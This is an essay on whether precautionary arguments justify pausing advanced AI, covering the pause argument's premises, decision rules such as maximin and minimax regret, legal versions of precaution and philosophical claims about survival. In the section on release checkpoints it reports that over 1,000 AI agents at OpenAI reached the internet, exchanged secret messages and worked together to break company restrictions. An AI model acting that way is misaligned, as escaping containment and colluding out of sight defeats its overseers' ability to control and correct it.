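# Whether precautionary moral arguments justify pausing advanced AI development

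## The argument for a pause and what would be paused

People who make the precautionary argument for pausing artificial intelligence (AI) hold that the most capable AI systems might kill or displace so many people that the companies building them have a moral duty to stop, or at least to delay releasing them, until someone can show that they are safe. Scientists, politicians and some of the companies' employees have made versions of this argument since 2023. They disagree about what should stop, and some want only to make a later stop possible. A *pause* is a deliberate, temporary stop to some part of this work. A *moratorium* is a pause that a law or treaty imposes, with either no fixed end or a condition for ending it.

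Most of the worry concerns *superintelligence*, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all cognitive tasks. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* notes that many leading AI companies openly aim to build it within the coming decade. The route that alarms people most is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do the research that produces their own more capable successors. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it is "hard to imagine a world where humanity can maintain control" over that process if nobody constrains it (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*).

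*Alignment* is the task of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. It is hard because developers train a modern system, adjusting an enormous number of internal settings until its output scores well, rather than writing goals into it directly. A system with a high score may have the intended goal or another goal that happened to produce the same output in training, and developers have no dependable way to tell which. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who believes that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

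The last piece of vocabulary comes from decision theory. The *expected value* of a choice is the sum of the values of all its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Take some invented figures: a technology has a 99% chance of saving one million lives and a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people now alive. Its expected value in lives is

0.99 × 1,000,000 − 0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = −79,010,000.

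So a disaster with a one in a hundred chance of happening far outweighs a benefit that is almost certain. By the same arithmetic, the value of a pause depends on how much it reduces that chance. Cutting it from 1% to 0.9% would save eight million lives in expectation, before subtracting any losses from the delay. However terrible the danger, a pause that didn't reduce the chance of disaster would save nobody.

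### The argument in premises

Set out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. Advanced AI may cause death on a vast scale, and may displace people from their jobs and from control over their own institutions.
2. Nobody could undo the harm afterwards.
3. Nobody can yet show that the harm will not happen.
4. The benefits of advanced AI can wait.
5. A pause would lower the risk.
6. When all of this is true of a technology, the people building it ought to wait.

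Therefore the developers of advanced AI ought to pause.

Geoff Ralston's *Stop!* (2026) makes nearly the whole argument for a pause. Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, warns that if humans lose control of advanced AI systems "we may never recover it", and compares our position then to that of chimpanzees now. He concedes that nobody knows whether the models will take over, but argues that nobody can know how they will act either, because developers cannot reliably align them. He expects AI to save lives, but thinks that specialised systems can do much of this without general superintelligence, such as self-driving cars and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He says a pause would give time to find out whether the work can safely continue, and on what conditions. Lost jobs play little part in his argument, and the economic pain he mentions would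 come from stopping.

Four of the premises are empirical, even where the evidence is thin. They concern whether AI could kill billions, whether survivors could regain control, whether anyone has a test that would rule the harm out, and whether a pause would make it less likely. The claim that the benefits can wait is partly empirical, because it depends on how many patients would go without a treatment during a pause, and partly moral, because it depends on whether anyone may ask that of them. The rule that says the danger creates a duty to pause is entirely moral, and people who call for a pause seldom spell it out.

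The word "may" has to mean the same thing in the argument's opening premise and in its rule. If it means only that disaster is conceivable, the premise is hard to dispute, but the rule would also stop a great deal of ordinary technology. If it means that disaster has a substantial probability, the rule is much easier to accept, but the premise is much harder to establish.

The argument also needs all of its premises. If people could repair the damage, companies could release their systems and fix what went wrong, as they do with most products. If somebody could show that a system was safe, there would be no reason to delay it. If the benefits cannot wait, a pause harms the people who need them, and if the pause does not reduce the risk, it harms them without making anyone safer. Someone could also accept all the facts and still reject the moral rule, perhaps because they think a large enough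 gain justifies a small enough risk of catastrophe.

This makes the argument more fragile than it sounds. A person who gives each of the six premises an 80% chance of being true, and treats them as independent, should give all six together only about a 26% chance (0.8^6). The true figure would be higher because the premises are not independent. Someone who thinks alignment is far from solved, for example, will probably find both the danger and the lack of proof more believable. Even if a premise is false, a different argument might still support a pause. The expected-value sum above does not rely on the claim that nobody can show AI to be safe.

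### What stops, who stops it, and for how long

A pause could apply to different stages of AI development. A developer could stop *training*, the long computing run that produces a new system. It could finish training but stop *internal use*, in which its own staff put the system to work, often on building the next one. Or it could continue both and hold back *public release*. AI companies have distinguished between stages in their own promises. In 2023 Anthropic undertook to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safeguards fell behind, a pledge that Sen. Bernie Sanders's office quotes back at the company in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. A government could also restrict the inputs to AI development. A bill that Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026 would halt the construction of new data centers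 until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI.

Who pauses matters just as much. A single company can act quickly, and *Meta's AI Chief Says Superintelligence Is Arriving* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Meta delayed its Muse models by months over safety concerns, but a company's rivals remain free to carry on. A state can bind every company on its territory, and a treaty can bind states if they sign it and keep to it. OpenAI says that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must settle the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, cites Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as saying he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as being "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down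 on similar terms. A person can consistently support a global pause and deny that any one laboratory should pause alone, because a pause could lower the risk if a treaty imposed it but not if a single firm adopted it.

A pause could end on a fixed date or when developers meet a safety condition. A fixed date makes the losses from a pause predictable, but it may arrive before anyone has learned more about whether the systems are safe. A safety condition fits the argument better, since the concern is that nobody can show the systems to be safe, but developers may take a very long time to meet it, or never manage to. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher propose a worldwide "Halt" on developing and deploying frontier systems until the field has justified confidence that it can resume without risking catastrophe. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research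 Institute, a nonprofit that regards extinction as the likely result of the present course. They accept that the halt might require decades of research, and they list slower benefits from AI among its drawbacks. A pause of that length depends far more on the premise that the benefits can wait than a six-month pause does. Campaigners may also make the end of a pause depend on public agreement, which no safety test can supply.

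### Why waiting before release is a different demand

The precautionary argument can support delaying the release of an AI system until it is safe without supporting a ban on developing it. People often treat the first conclusion as if it implied the second.

Members of the public cannot use an AI system to design a deadly virus if its developer gives them no access to it. The developer can train the system, test it for exactly this ability, and refuse to release it if the results are bad. The fact that nobody can yet show the system to be safe is even a reason to build it with access restricted, because testers need a system to test. Drug regulation similarly lets a company develop a medicine and test it under controlled conditions, but not sell it until the regulator has seen the results. Keeping a system inside one company also limits job losses, because it replaces few workers elsewhere.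 For harms like these, the six premises support only a checkpoint before release.

The argument for a ban on development needs the further premise that the harm can start before release. A system could escape its developer's control during training or testing. The company could use it internally to build something more dangerous, or thieves could copy it. A company that has spent billions on a system may also find reasons to sell it whatever the tests show.

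Loss of control inside a laboratory has already happened. According to Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, the public learned in July 2026 that more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI had found their own way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. A checkpoint before public release would have done nothing about this, which is a serious argument against relying on one alone. The episode is weaker evidence for a general ban on development. It shows that one company's containment failed and its monitoring was slow, so one could reasonably conclude that laboratories need much better containment before they train anything stronger. Whether to restrict development further depends on whether containment can keep up with more capable systems, which cannot be determined from a single breakout.

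### Who has asked for what

The first appeal for a pause to reach a wide public was the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published in March, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model. The letter called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act quickly. Developers were to use the time to write shared safety protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". By early May the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and of Elon Musk. It said explicitly that it was not calling for a pause on AI development in general, and its proposal would have left GPT-4 on the market. The leading laboratories continued to train larger models.

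In October 2025 the same institute organized a call for a much stronger measure, prohibiting the development of superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, signed it along with Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The call has since gathered more than 71,000 signatures. It dropped the earlier appeal's fixed date and targeted a kind of system that did not yet exist, rather than the next generation of models.

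In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies, including Amodei and Pachocki, made a more cautious request. *Pacing the Frontier* asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and it commits its signatories only to having the option. Barnett and Scher, who call such tools an "Off Switch", want them because they expect the world to need a Halt.

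Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went furthest in legal terms. Their bill of September 2026 combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on advanced AI, which covers systems trained with 10^25 or more computing operations. The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has its staff and has set clear rules, according to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026). This condition is administrative, and meeting it would not in itself show that anyone has solved alignment. *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that after the pause, companies would have to file plans with the department before development and get its approval before public deployment.

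The definition of superintelligence is a problem for the permanent ban. Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines a superintelligent system as one that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that a developer could easily modify to do so. This is a far lower bar than outperforming all humans at essentially everything. Depending on how a court read "broad range", the ban could cover systems that companies already sell.

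Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, for different reasons. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". He objects to taking the gamble at all, whatever the odds. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. Someone who shares Scholz's view of the odds hardly needs a special precautionary rule, because ordinary expected-value reasoning would already count against continuing. The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress and had not cleared committee by late November.

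Ralston's plea, published that same month, is instead addressed to individual researchers at the leading companies. He asks them to stop working on recursive self-improvement and general superintelligence, and he sets no date for a return. Wang's warning about losing control came four days later. Within hours, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a co-sponsor of the Sanders and Casar bill, shared it and demanded that Congress pause advanced AI development. Faisal points out that Wang himself had not called for a halt.

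## What precautionary principles require, and the charge that they forbid everything

People who think the danger from AI creates a duty to pause usually appeal to a *precautionary principle*, which calls for protective action against a serious threat before anyone has proved the threat. Environmental treaties have contained such principles since the 1980s, but there is no generally agreed wording. An AI company could satisfy some versions by testing its systems more carefully, while others would require it to stop developing them.

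### Damage, evidence and remedy

Most versions of the precautionary principle share a form that the philosopher Neil Manson set out in 2002. Each specifies a level of damage, a level of evidence that an activity could cause it, and a remedy that is required once a case reaches both levels. How strict a principle is depends on these three choices. A principle that bans any activity that anyone can imagine harming somebody would have banned bicycles, but almost nobody would object to one that requires further study of an activity when good evidence shows it could end human life.

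The best-known version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", the principle rules out using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". It does not require anyone to stop an activity.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* presents Rio's version alongside a stronger one, written by a group of scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists at the Wingspread conference in 1998. The Wingspread statement calls for precautionary measures against any threat of harm to health or the environment, and it puts the burden of proof on the people who want to carry on the activity. The group also asked for a democratic process and a comparison of all the alternatives, including doing nothing. Someone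 who relies on Wingspread to justify a pause therefore has to compare the pause with the other options.

The European Commission's communication of 2000 is closer to the Rio Declaration and gives officials instructions. They should first have scientists evaluate the possible harm. Any measure they take should be proportionate, consistent with how they treat similar risks, and open to revision as the evidence improves. They should also examine its costs and benefits, though the Commission says proportionality "cannot be reduced to an economic cost-benefit analysis" (quoted in Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*). A temporary pause with regular reviews fits these instructions better than a permanent ban.

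"Do not act until safety is shown" is a much stricter demand than "uncertainty is no excuse for inaction." Suppose a government wants AI companies to test new models for the ability to design viruses, and a company objects that nobody has proved its model dangerous. Under the Rio Declaration, that lack of proof is no reason to put off the tests. But the company could accept the tests and continue training, because the declaration does not require development to wait for the results. The argument for a pause therefore needs either the stricter demand or a separate reason to think a pause is the right remedy. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the stricter demand usually requires developers to show safety up to some threshold, not beyond all doubt, though who should set that threshold is a further moral question.

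### Choosing by the worst case

Philosophers who want a more exact principle than treaties provide often turn to *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin requires only a ranking of outcomes, not their probabilities, so it suits a danger whose likelihood is in dispute. But it works badly as a general rule. If one option yields 7 with good luck and 6 with bad luck, and another yields 15 or 5, maximin selects the first because 6 is better than 5. It does so even if good luck has a probability of 99%, when the options average 6.99 and 14.9.

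The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore restricted it. In a 2006 paper that draws on John Rawls, he defended maximin only where four things are true:

1. Nobody can know the probabilities, or the available estimates are extremely insecure.
2. The people deciding care little about any gains beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
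4. The threats are realistic.

His everyday example is insurance, where a homeowner pays a premium she will hardly miss to rule out a loss she could not bear.

The table below shows the simplest version of the choice about AI. Its numbers are invented, and it assumes that a pause works, meaning that if advanced AI is dangerous, developers find out in time and do not build it.

| | AI turns out safe | AI turns out unsafe |
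|---|---|---|
| Build now | Cures and wealth come early (+10) | Nearly everyone dies (−100) |
| Pause | The same gains come later (+6) | People live on without advanced AI (0) |

The worst result of building is −100 and the worst result of pausing is 0, so maximin favors pausing. Under expected value, the answer depends on the probability p that AI is unsafe. Compared with pausing, building gains 4 points if AI is safe and loses 100 if it is not, so the two options are equal when 4 × (1 − p) = 100 × p, or p is about 3.8%. Building has the higher expected value only when p is below that figure. Maximin favors pausing even if p is one in a billion, which is why Gardiner's conditions for using it matter so much.

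Even a poor estimate of the danger is some information, so the condition about probabilities may be harder to meet than the enormous differences between experts' estimates suggest. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, doubts that decision-makers are ever, or almost ever, completely ignorant, and thinks it unreasonable to throw away their partial evidence. Greg Bognar argues that the special rule is unnecessary anyway, because people who know nothing about the odds can reach Gardiner's answers by treating every outcome as equally likely and maximizing expected value. In the table, even odds give expected values of −45 for building and +3 for pausing. Sven Ove Hansson calls this sort of move the "tuxedo fallacy", because it treats an unknown danger as if it came with the known odds of a casino. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) offers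 a reason to drop the condition altogether: a person may reasonably pay more attention to bad scenarios even when she knows the exact probabilities.

The case for a pause is weakest on the condition about gains. The difference between +10 and +6 may mean only more comfort for a healthy thirty-year-old, but it means the rest of his life for a man dying of a disease that advanced AI would soon cure. He lives if companies build advanced AI and it is safe, and he dies in the other three cells of the table. If they build it, he loses nothing except perhaps a little time, so caution on his own behalf gives him no reason to want a pause.

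Gardiner's defenders can answer that the decision belongs to a whole society, which may regard extinction as so bad that no gain could make up for it. The economist Jonathan Aldred reads the condition this way. But the society includes the patients, possibly a great many of them. The condition is more plausible for a pause lasting months than for one lasting decades, and more plausible if specialised systems can supply much of the new medicine in the meantime, as Ralston expects.

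Hardly anyone would dispute that the death of nearly everyone is unacceptable, but there is more disagreement about whether the threat is realistic. David Resnik, who defends a precautionary principle of his own, requires scientific arguments that a threat is plausible, such as precedent, analogy and coherence, but not a minimum probability. According to Druzin and colleagues, the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, dismissed the threats behind a Californian safety bill in 2024 as "speculative fiction". Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, also doubted in 2025 that the evidence was good enough to trigger the principle. The breakout of OpenAI's agents in 2026 has since provided something of a precedent for loss of control, but it is far from a precedent for extinction.

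The table also depends on the assumption that a pause works. Hansson's example of a dying lake shows how much this matters. Adding iron acetate may save the lake, may be unnecessary or may be useless, but in every case it will harm animals that drink the water. If the death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5, the worst case is −17 with treatment and −12 without it. Under maximin, the lake should therefore be left untreated.

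For AI, the equivalent is a pause that fails, perhaps because a rival country builds the system anyway. People give up the benefits and still die. If that outcome scores −104, maximin recommends building, because the worst outcome of building scores −100.

Another cautious rule, *minimax regret*, gives the opposite advice. It measures how far each option falls short of the best option in the same circumstances, and selects the one whose largest shortfall is smallest. Building falls short by 100 points if a pause would have worked, while pausing falls short by only 4 if AI was safe all along or the pause fails. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke favour this rule partly because it still supports precautions that may not work, provided the damage they might prevent is large enough. Hansson keeps to maximin because he takes precaution to mean avoiding the worst case. So if there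 is a realistic chance that a pause will fail, the advice to pause does not follow from caution alone.

### The argument from ruin

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a writer on risk, and four co-authors defended precaution in a different way in a 2014 paper about genetically modified crops. They distinguish local, recoverable harm from *ruin*, which allows no recovery. Cost-benefit analysis averages gains and losses over many attempts, but that average is of little use when a single loss can rule out any further attempts. Small risks of ruin also accumulate. If each attempt carries a 1% risk, the chance of surviving 100 attempts is 0.99^100, or about 37%, and for 500 attempts it is below 1%. They conclude that where damage could spread through an entire global system, no benefit justifies continuing to take the risk.

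AI fits this pattern because software spreads worldwide and each more capable generation is another attempt. But the chance of survival falls towards zero only if the risk per attempt stays high. If developers start with a risk of 1% and halve it with every generation, the chance of surviving all of them, however many there are, is about 98%. The argument therefore supports making each generation safer than the last, and pausing if developers can't.

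Stopping does not remove every risk of ruin either. Each year without advanced AI is another year of exposure to pandemics and nuclear war, and if AI would reduce those risks, the same arithmetic counts against a long pause. A rule that the philosopher Martin Peterson formulated in 2003 excludes any act with a non-zero probability of a sufficiently terrible outcome. Applied strictly to AI, it would probably exclude every option.

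### A rule that forbids its own remedy

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made this the most famous objection to strong precautionary principles. The version he attacks requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. In *Precautions & nature* he argues that such a principle "condemns the very steps that it requires", because regulation always creates risks of its own. *Germline gene editing and the precautionary principle* gives the example of climate change. Failing to cut emissions will probably cause many deaths, but the economic effects of cutting them may make many people worse off, so the principle requires governments both to cut emissions and not to. The same reasoning applies to an AI pause. Training a more capable model might kill people, but delaying it might too, by holding up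 a vaccine or by leaving the lead to a less careful developer.

According to Ethics Unwrapped, Sunstein also argues that people overlook this because they feel losses more keenly than missed gains and tend to trust what is natural over what is new. People can picture the victims of a rogue AI more easily than the patients who miss out on a drug that nobody has invented yet.

The objection defeats the rule Sunstein describes, but few people defend that rule. The economist Alan Randall points out that the paralysis arises only if any risk, however small, triggers the principle and the risks of acting and not acting are about equal. Most versions of the principle apply only to severe dangers, and in past cases the risks have usually been lopsided. Regulators who waited for proof that asbestos damages the lungs did far more harm than an early restriction would have.

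The philosopher Daniel Steel built a principle around this reply. He requires *consistency*, meaning that the principle may not both recommend and reject a precaution at the same levels of damage and evidence. He also requires *efficiency*, meaning that regulators should choose the least costly precaution that passes this test. To use his principle, a regulator chooses a safety target, then looks for the lowest standard of evidence at which the principle does not contradict itself.

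Suppose the target is to avoid human extinction. If a conceivable threat is enough to trigger the principle, the principle contradicts itself, because a pause could also conceivably lead to extinction, perhaps by leaving nobody with the AI that would have stopped an engineered plague. If the threat must have a plausible mechanism with some evidence behind it, AI development probably still triggers the principle but a pause may not, which would remove the contradiction. But if the target is to avoid millions of deaths, a long delay could trigger the principle as well, and the contradiction returns. On Steel's terms, then, the consistency of the case for a long pause depends on treating extinction as different in kind from other mass death. Steel's principle also requires efficiency, so if strict containment and testing would meet the target at a lower cost, it favors them over a pause.

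Sunstein also objects to weak versions like Rio's, calling them trivial because no reasonable person could disagree with them. Steel replies that they exclude a good deal, including any decision method that requires numerical probabilities. People also break the weak rule in practice. John McGinnis, a legal scholar quoted by Druzin and colleagues, opposes regulating AI for existential risk partly because there is "no consensus" that the risk is real, and would wait until regulators know more. This is very close to the excuse Rio was meant to remove. Sunstein himself accepts an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities, so even his critique leaves room for precaution about AI.

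### Peterson's proof

Changing the wording of the principle does less to answer Peterson, who attacked it with a mathematical proof. Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, argued that no version can reasonably guide decisions that may have fatal outcomes, because any version will conflict with ordinary requirements of rational choice. He uses comparisons such as "more likely" instead of exact probabilities, and calls an outcome fatal if it is bad enough to call for precaution. His stronger theorem, as Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets it out, has four premises:

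- *Dominance*: if one act turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, nobody should prefer the other.
- *Total order*: a decision-maker can compare any two acts, never prefers each of them to the other, and if she prefers A to B and B to C, also prefers A to C.
- *Archimedes*: if a good outcome becomes less likely and a merely decent one more likely, some non-negligible fall in the likelihood of a fatal outcome would exactly make up for it.
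- *Precaution*: if two acts could have equally bad fatal outcomes, neither negligibly unlikely, and one act is sufficiently more likely to have such an outcome, the safer act is preferable.

A gamble that pays +10, +5, −5 or −10, each with a probability of 25%, illustrates the Archimedes premise. Cutting the chance of +10 to 15% and raising the chance of +5 to 35% makes the gamble worse. Then cutting the chance of −10 to 15% and raising the chance of −5 to 35% makes up for the loss and returns the average to zero.

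The clash comes from the last two premises. Archimedes implies that two acts can be equally good even though one is more likely to prove fatal, because the riskier one offers better prospects otherwise, while the precautionary premise implies that the safer act must be better. Someone who thinks that enough extra cures could balance a real increase in the risk of catastrophe from releasing a model accepts Archimedes, and so cannot consistently accept the precautionary premise.

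Boyer-Kassem replies that believers in precaution had no reason to accept the Archimedes condition. They think some outcomes are too bad for any benefit to offset, so the theorem shows only that they disagree with cost-benefit analysis, which they say openly. He also objects that Peterson's framework needs a list of the possible outcomes, while precaution may matter most when the harm is unforeseen, as with the damage chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer.

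His remaining objection is that Peterson's precautionary premise states the principle badly, because it compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each act. He imagines a repair team at a leaking nuclear plant. Suppose, for illustration, that one repair method kills the team in one scenario with a probability of 10%, and another kills them in five scenarios with a probability of 4% each. Peterson's premise compares 10% with 4% and so favours the second method, even though its total risk of death is 20%, twice that of the first. The premise would be a poor guide to AI, which might kill people in many different ways.

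Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, rules out much of this escape. He drops dominance and total order, allows that people may be unable to compare some likelihoods and values, and weakens Archimedes to the claim that, in at least one pair of acts, the one with a sufficiently higher risk of catastrophe is still acceptable. The contradiction remains. To avoid it, a believer in precaution has to say that no such pair exists and that no benefit, however large, could make up for the extra risk.

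Most defenders want a less absolute principle, but Stefánsson proves that softening it creates problems. If they may overlook small differences in catastrophic risk, their preferences can become circular. Imagine ten upgrades to an AI model, each with a worthwhile benefit and an added risk too small to count. Every version is preferable to the one before it, yet the last is so much riskier than the original that precaution favours the original. If they may instead ignore catastrophic risk below some threshold, a regulator can approve twenty products one at a time and then have to reject the same twenty as a group. She could avoid this only by assessing together every product she will ever consider, which nobody can do. AI companies release new abilities in small steps, so the problem is practical as well as logical. Steel treats the result as a guide to which standard axioms a believer in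 precaution must give up.

Stewart suggests weighing trade-offs first and applying caution afterwards. A decision-maker keeps every option that has the highest expected value on at least one credible estimate of the probabilities, then uses a cautious rule to choose among those that remain. The tipping point in the build-or-pause table was about 3.8%. If credible estimates of the danger run from 1% to 20%, both options remain, and maximin then selects the pause. If every credible estimate is below 3.8%, only building remains, so maximin cannot select the pause.

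According to *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement*, Peterson would keep the principle as a rule about what to believe. On this view, regulators should prefer false alarms to missed dangers and consider the views of all the experts. That could justify judging a model dangerous on fairly thin evidence, but it would not settle what to do about the model.

### The case for letting innovation run

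Other critics are concerned more with the benefits precaution would prevent than with its coherence. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, argued in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that experimenting with new technology should be legal by default, and that policies based on worst-case scenarios prevent the best-case ones. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, made a similar argument about AI in 2019. Castro and McLaughlin warn, in passages quoted by Druzin and colleagues, that precaution will "limit innovation and discourage adoption", and they blame "exaggerated fears of AI" for rules that go further than the actual problems require. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen went further, counting the precautionary principle among the enemies of progress and describing deaths that faster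 AI development would have prevented as a form of murder.

For most products this is a strong case. If a hiring tool turns out to discriminate, its victims can sue, the company can withdraw it, and lawmakers can write a better rule than they could have written in advance. But these remedies, and Thierer's trial and error in general, work only if people survive the mistake and can correct it. Castro and McLaughlin's complaint about exaggerated fears is a claim about evidence, so it could have been right about the AI of 2019 and wrong about the AI of 2026.

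Andreessen's argument has the same form as the one he rejects. He identifies a grave harm, the deaths of people whom AI would have saved, treats it as certain enough to act on, and concludes that nobody may slow AI development. If he refused to weigh those deaths against others, Sunstein's objection would apply to him as much as to the strictest advocate of a ban.

### Whether the surviving versions demand a pause

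The weak principle survives these objections. It forbids governments from using uncertainty as a reason to do nothing about a serious threat, and McGinnis's argument shows that this matters. But a government can comply by mandating tests, containment and monitoring, so the principle does not by itself require a pause.

A stronger principle also avoids the charge if its defenders confine it to plausible catastrophes and apply Steel's test of consistency. They must then either reject all trade-offs above some level of risk or follow Stewart's order, which puts trade-offs first. Stewart's order looks more defensible, because good evidence that the risk is low could change the decision. A principle of this kind can require a pause in training the most capable systems, but only if less burdensome precautions would be inadequate and the pause would lower the risk. It supports a short pause with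 reviews over a halt of several decades, since the losses from waiting grow with time.

Even advocates of a long halt stop relying on precaution at some point. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, argues on precautionary grounds that governments should set "conservative limits on AI development" because nobody knows where the catastrophic thresholds are. But it leaves the length of the halt to ordinary cost-benefit analysis, since the precautionary principle does not settle that choice. It says five years might reduce the risk substantially, though it might not be enough, and advises leaders to weigh the risks and benefits of different lengths.

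### Precaution in international law

Lawyers have mostly used the principle to argue for regulating AI, without specifying a pause. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, law professors in Hong Kong, argue that precaution is a general principle of international law and that, combined with the human right to life, it already obliges states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction.

Treaties on chemicals and biotechnology have extended the precautionary principle from the environment to public health. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea tied precaution to a state's duty of due diligence, which applies wherever there are "plausible indications of potential risks". The UN Human Rights Committee holds that the right to life covers reasonably foreseeable threats, even if nobody dies, and in a case against Australia it considered sea-level rise 10 to 15 years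 ahead. Human rights law does not bind AI companies directly, but it obliges states to protect people, including those in other countries, from what companies do.

The argument is weakest where it extends precaution from the environment and public health to AI. Druzin and colleagues cite contrary authorities in their own notes. A World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law, and the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst wrote in 2007 that in general international law it applied only to the environment. In a case about police protection, the European Court of Human Rights required a "real and immediate risk" to life, which would be hard to establish from a disputed forecast about future AI.

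If the argument succeeds, states must regulate AI through continuing risk assessment, licensing, supervision and penalties. They keep some freedom to choose the means, and Druzin and colleagues leave the exact form open. Their most demanding proposal is that states should not let companies put AI products on the market until the possible adverse effects are fully understood. This would delay release, perhaps for a very long time, but it would not in itself stop anyone from training a model.

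On a more modest reading, precaution permits states to act but does not require them to. Even this reading could protect a government that restricted AI. In a dispute over asbestos, the World Trade Organization's appeal body ruled that a state setting health policy may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. A government that banned imports of a dangerous AI product might use the same defense if a trading partner complained.

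Other legal writers ask for different remedies. *Regulating scientific and technological uncertainty*, which covers AI in human genomics, treats the principle as a general policy guide and denies that anyone ever meant it as a definitive decision-making tool. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) applies it to a different danger, that people might mistreat AI systems that turn out to matter morally. Because nobody can rule this out, it argues for giving such systems limited legal agency, which would allow development to continue.

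## Whether staying alive comes before every other moral question

People who refuse to trade any benefit against a risk of catastrophe have to explain why no benefit could ever be large enough. One explanation is that survival is unlike other goods because all the others depend on it. In steps, the argument is:

1. Only the living can discuss, value or correct anything.
2. Survival is therefore a precondition of every other moral good.
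3. People must secure a precondition before they pursue anything that depends on it.
4. So nothing else can justify putting survival at risk.

Anyone who could defend all four steps would hardly need to know how likely an AI disaster is. The first step is nearly a truism. Several philosophers have defended something like the claim about preconditions, though they disagree about who or what has to survive. The argument's problems begin with the next step.

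### Survival as a precondition

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave a modest version of the view that survival comes first in *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). He argues that anyone who asks how people should live together already assumes that they want to live, because the question is concerned with "social arrangements for continued existence, not with those of a suicide club". He treats this wish as a fact about most people that could have been otherwise, but he says that without it words like danger, harm and cure would make no sense.

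Hart then adds some obvious facts about human beings and works out which rules any society needs. People can easily kill one another, so every society restricts violence. People are also roughly equal in power. Even the strongest must sleep, so nobody can dominate the rest for long without help, and this gives everyone a reason to accept mutual restraint. A superintelligent system that never slept and needed no allies would lack that reason, which is a serious worry about building one.

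But Hart concludes only that if people want to survive, their law and morality must contain certain rules. He does not say they must want survival above everything else. He notes that the classical natural law thinkers ranked survival as the "lowest stratum" of the human good, below such things as cultivating the mind.

In *Technology and Responsibility*, the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas (1972) argued that people now have a duty to keep humanity in existence, since without it nobody could have obligations at all. Earlier moralists could take humanity's presence for granted because nobody had the power to end it, he argued, but technology has given people that power. Franzini Tibaldeo and Frogneux (2020) explain in *The Dialectical Dynamic of Life's Self-Preservation in Hans Jonas' Philosophical Biology* that he ranked this duty above duties concerning the quality of future people's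 lives in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). The 1972 essay holds that humanity ought to continue "even with a persistent preponderance of unhappiness over happiness". That is hard to accept, because it could require people to have children whom they expected to be miserable.

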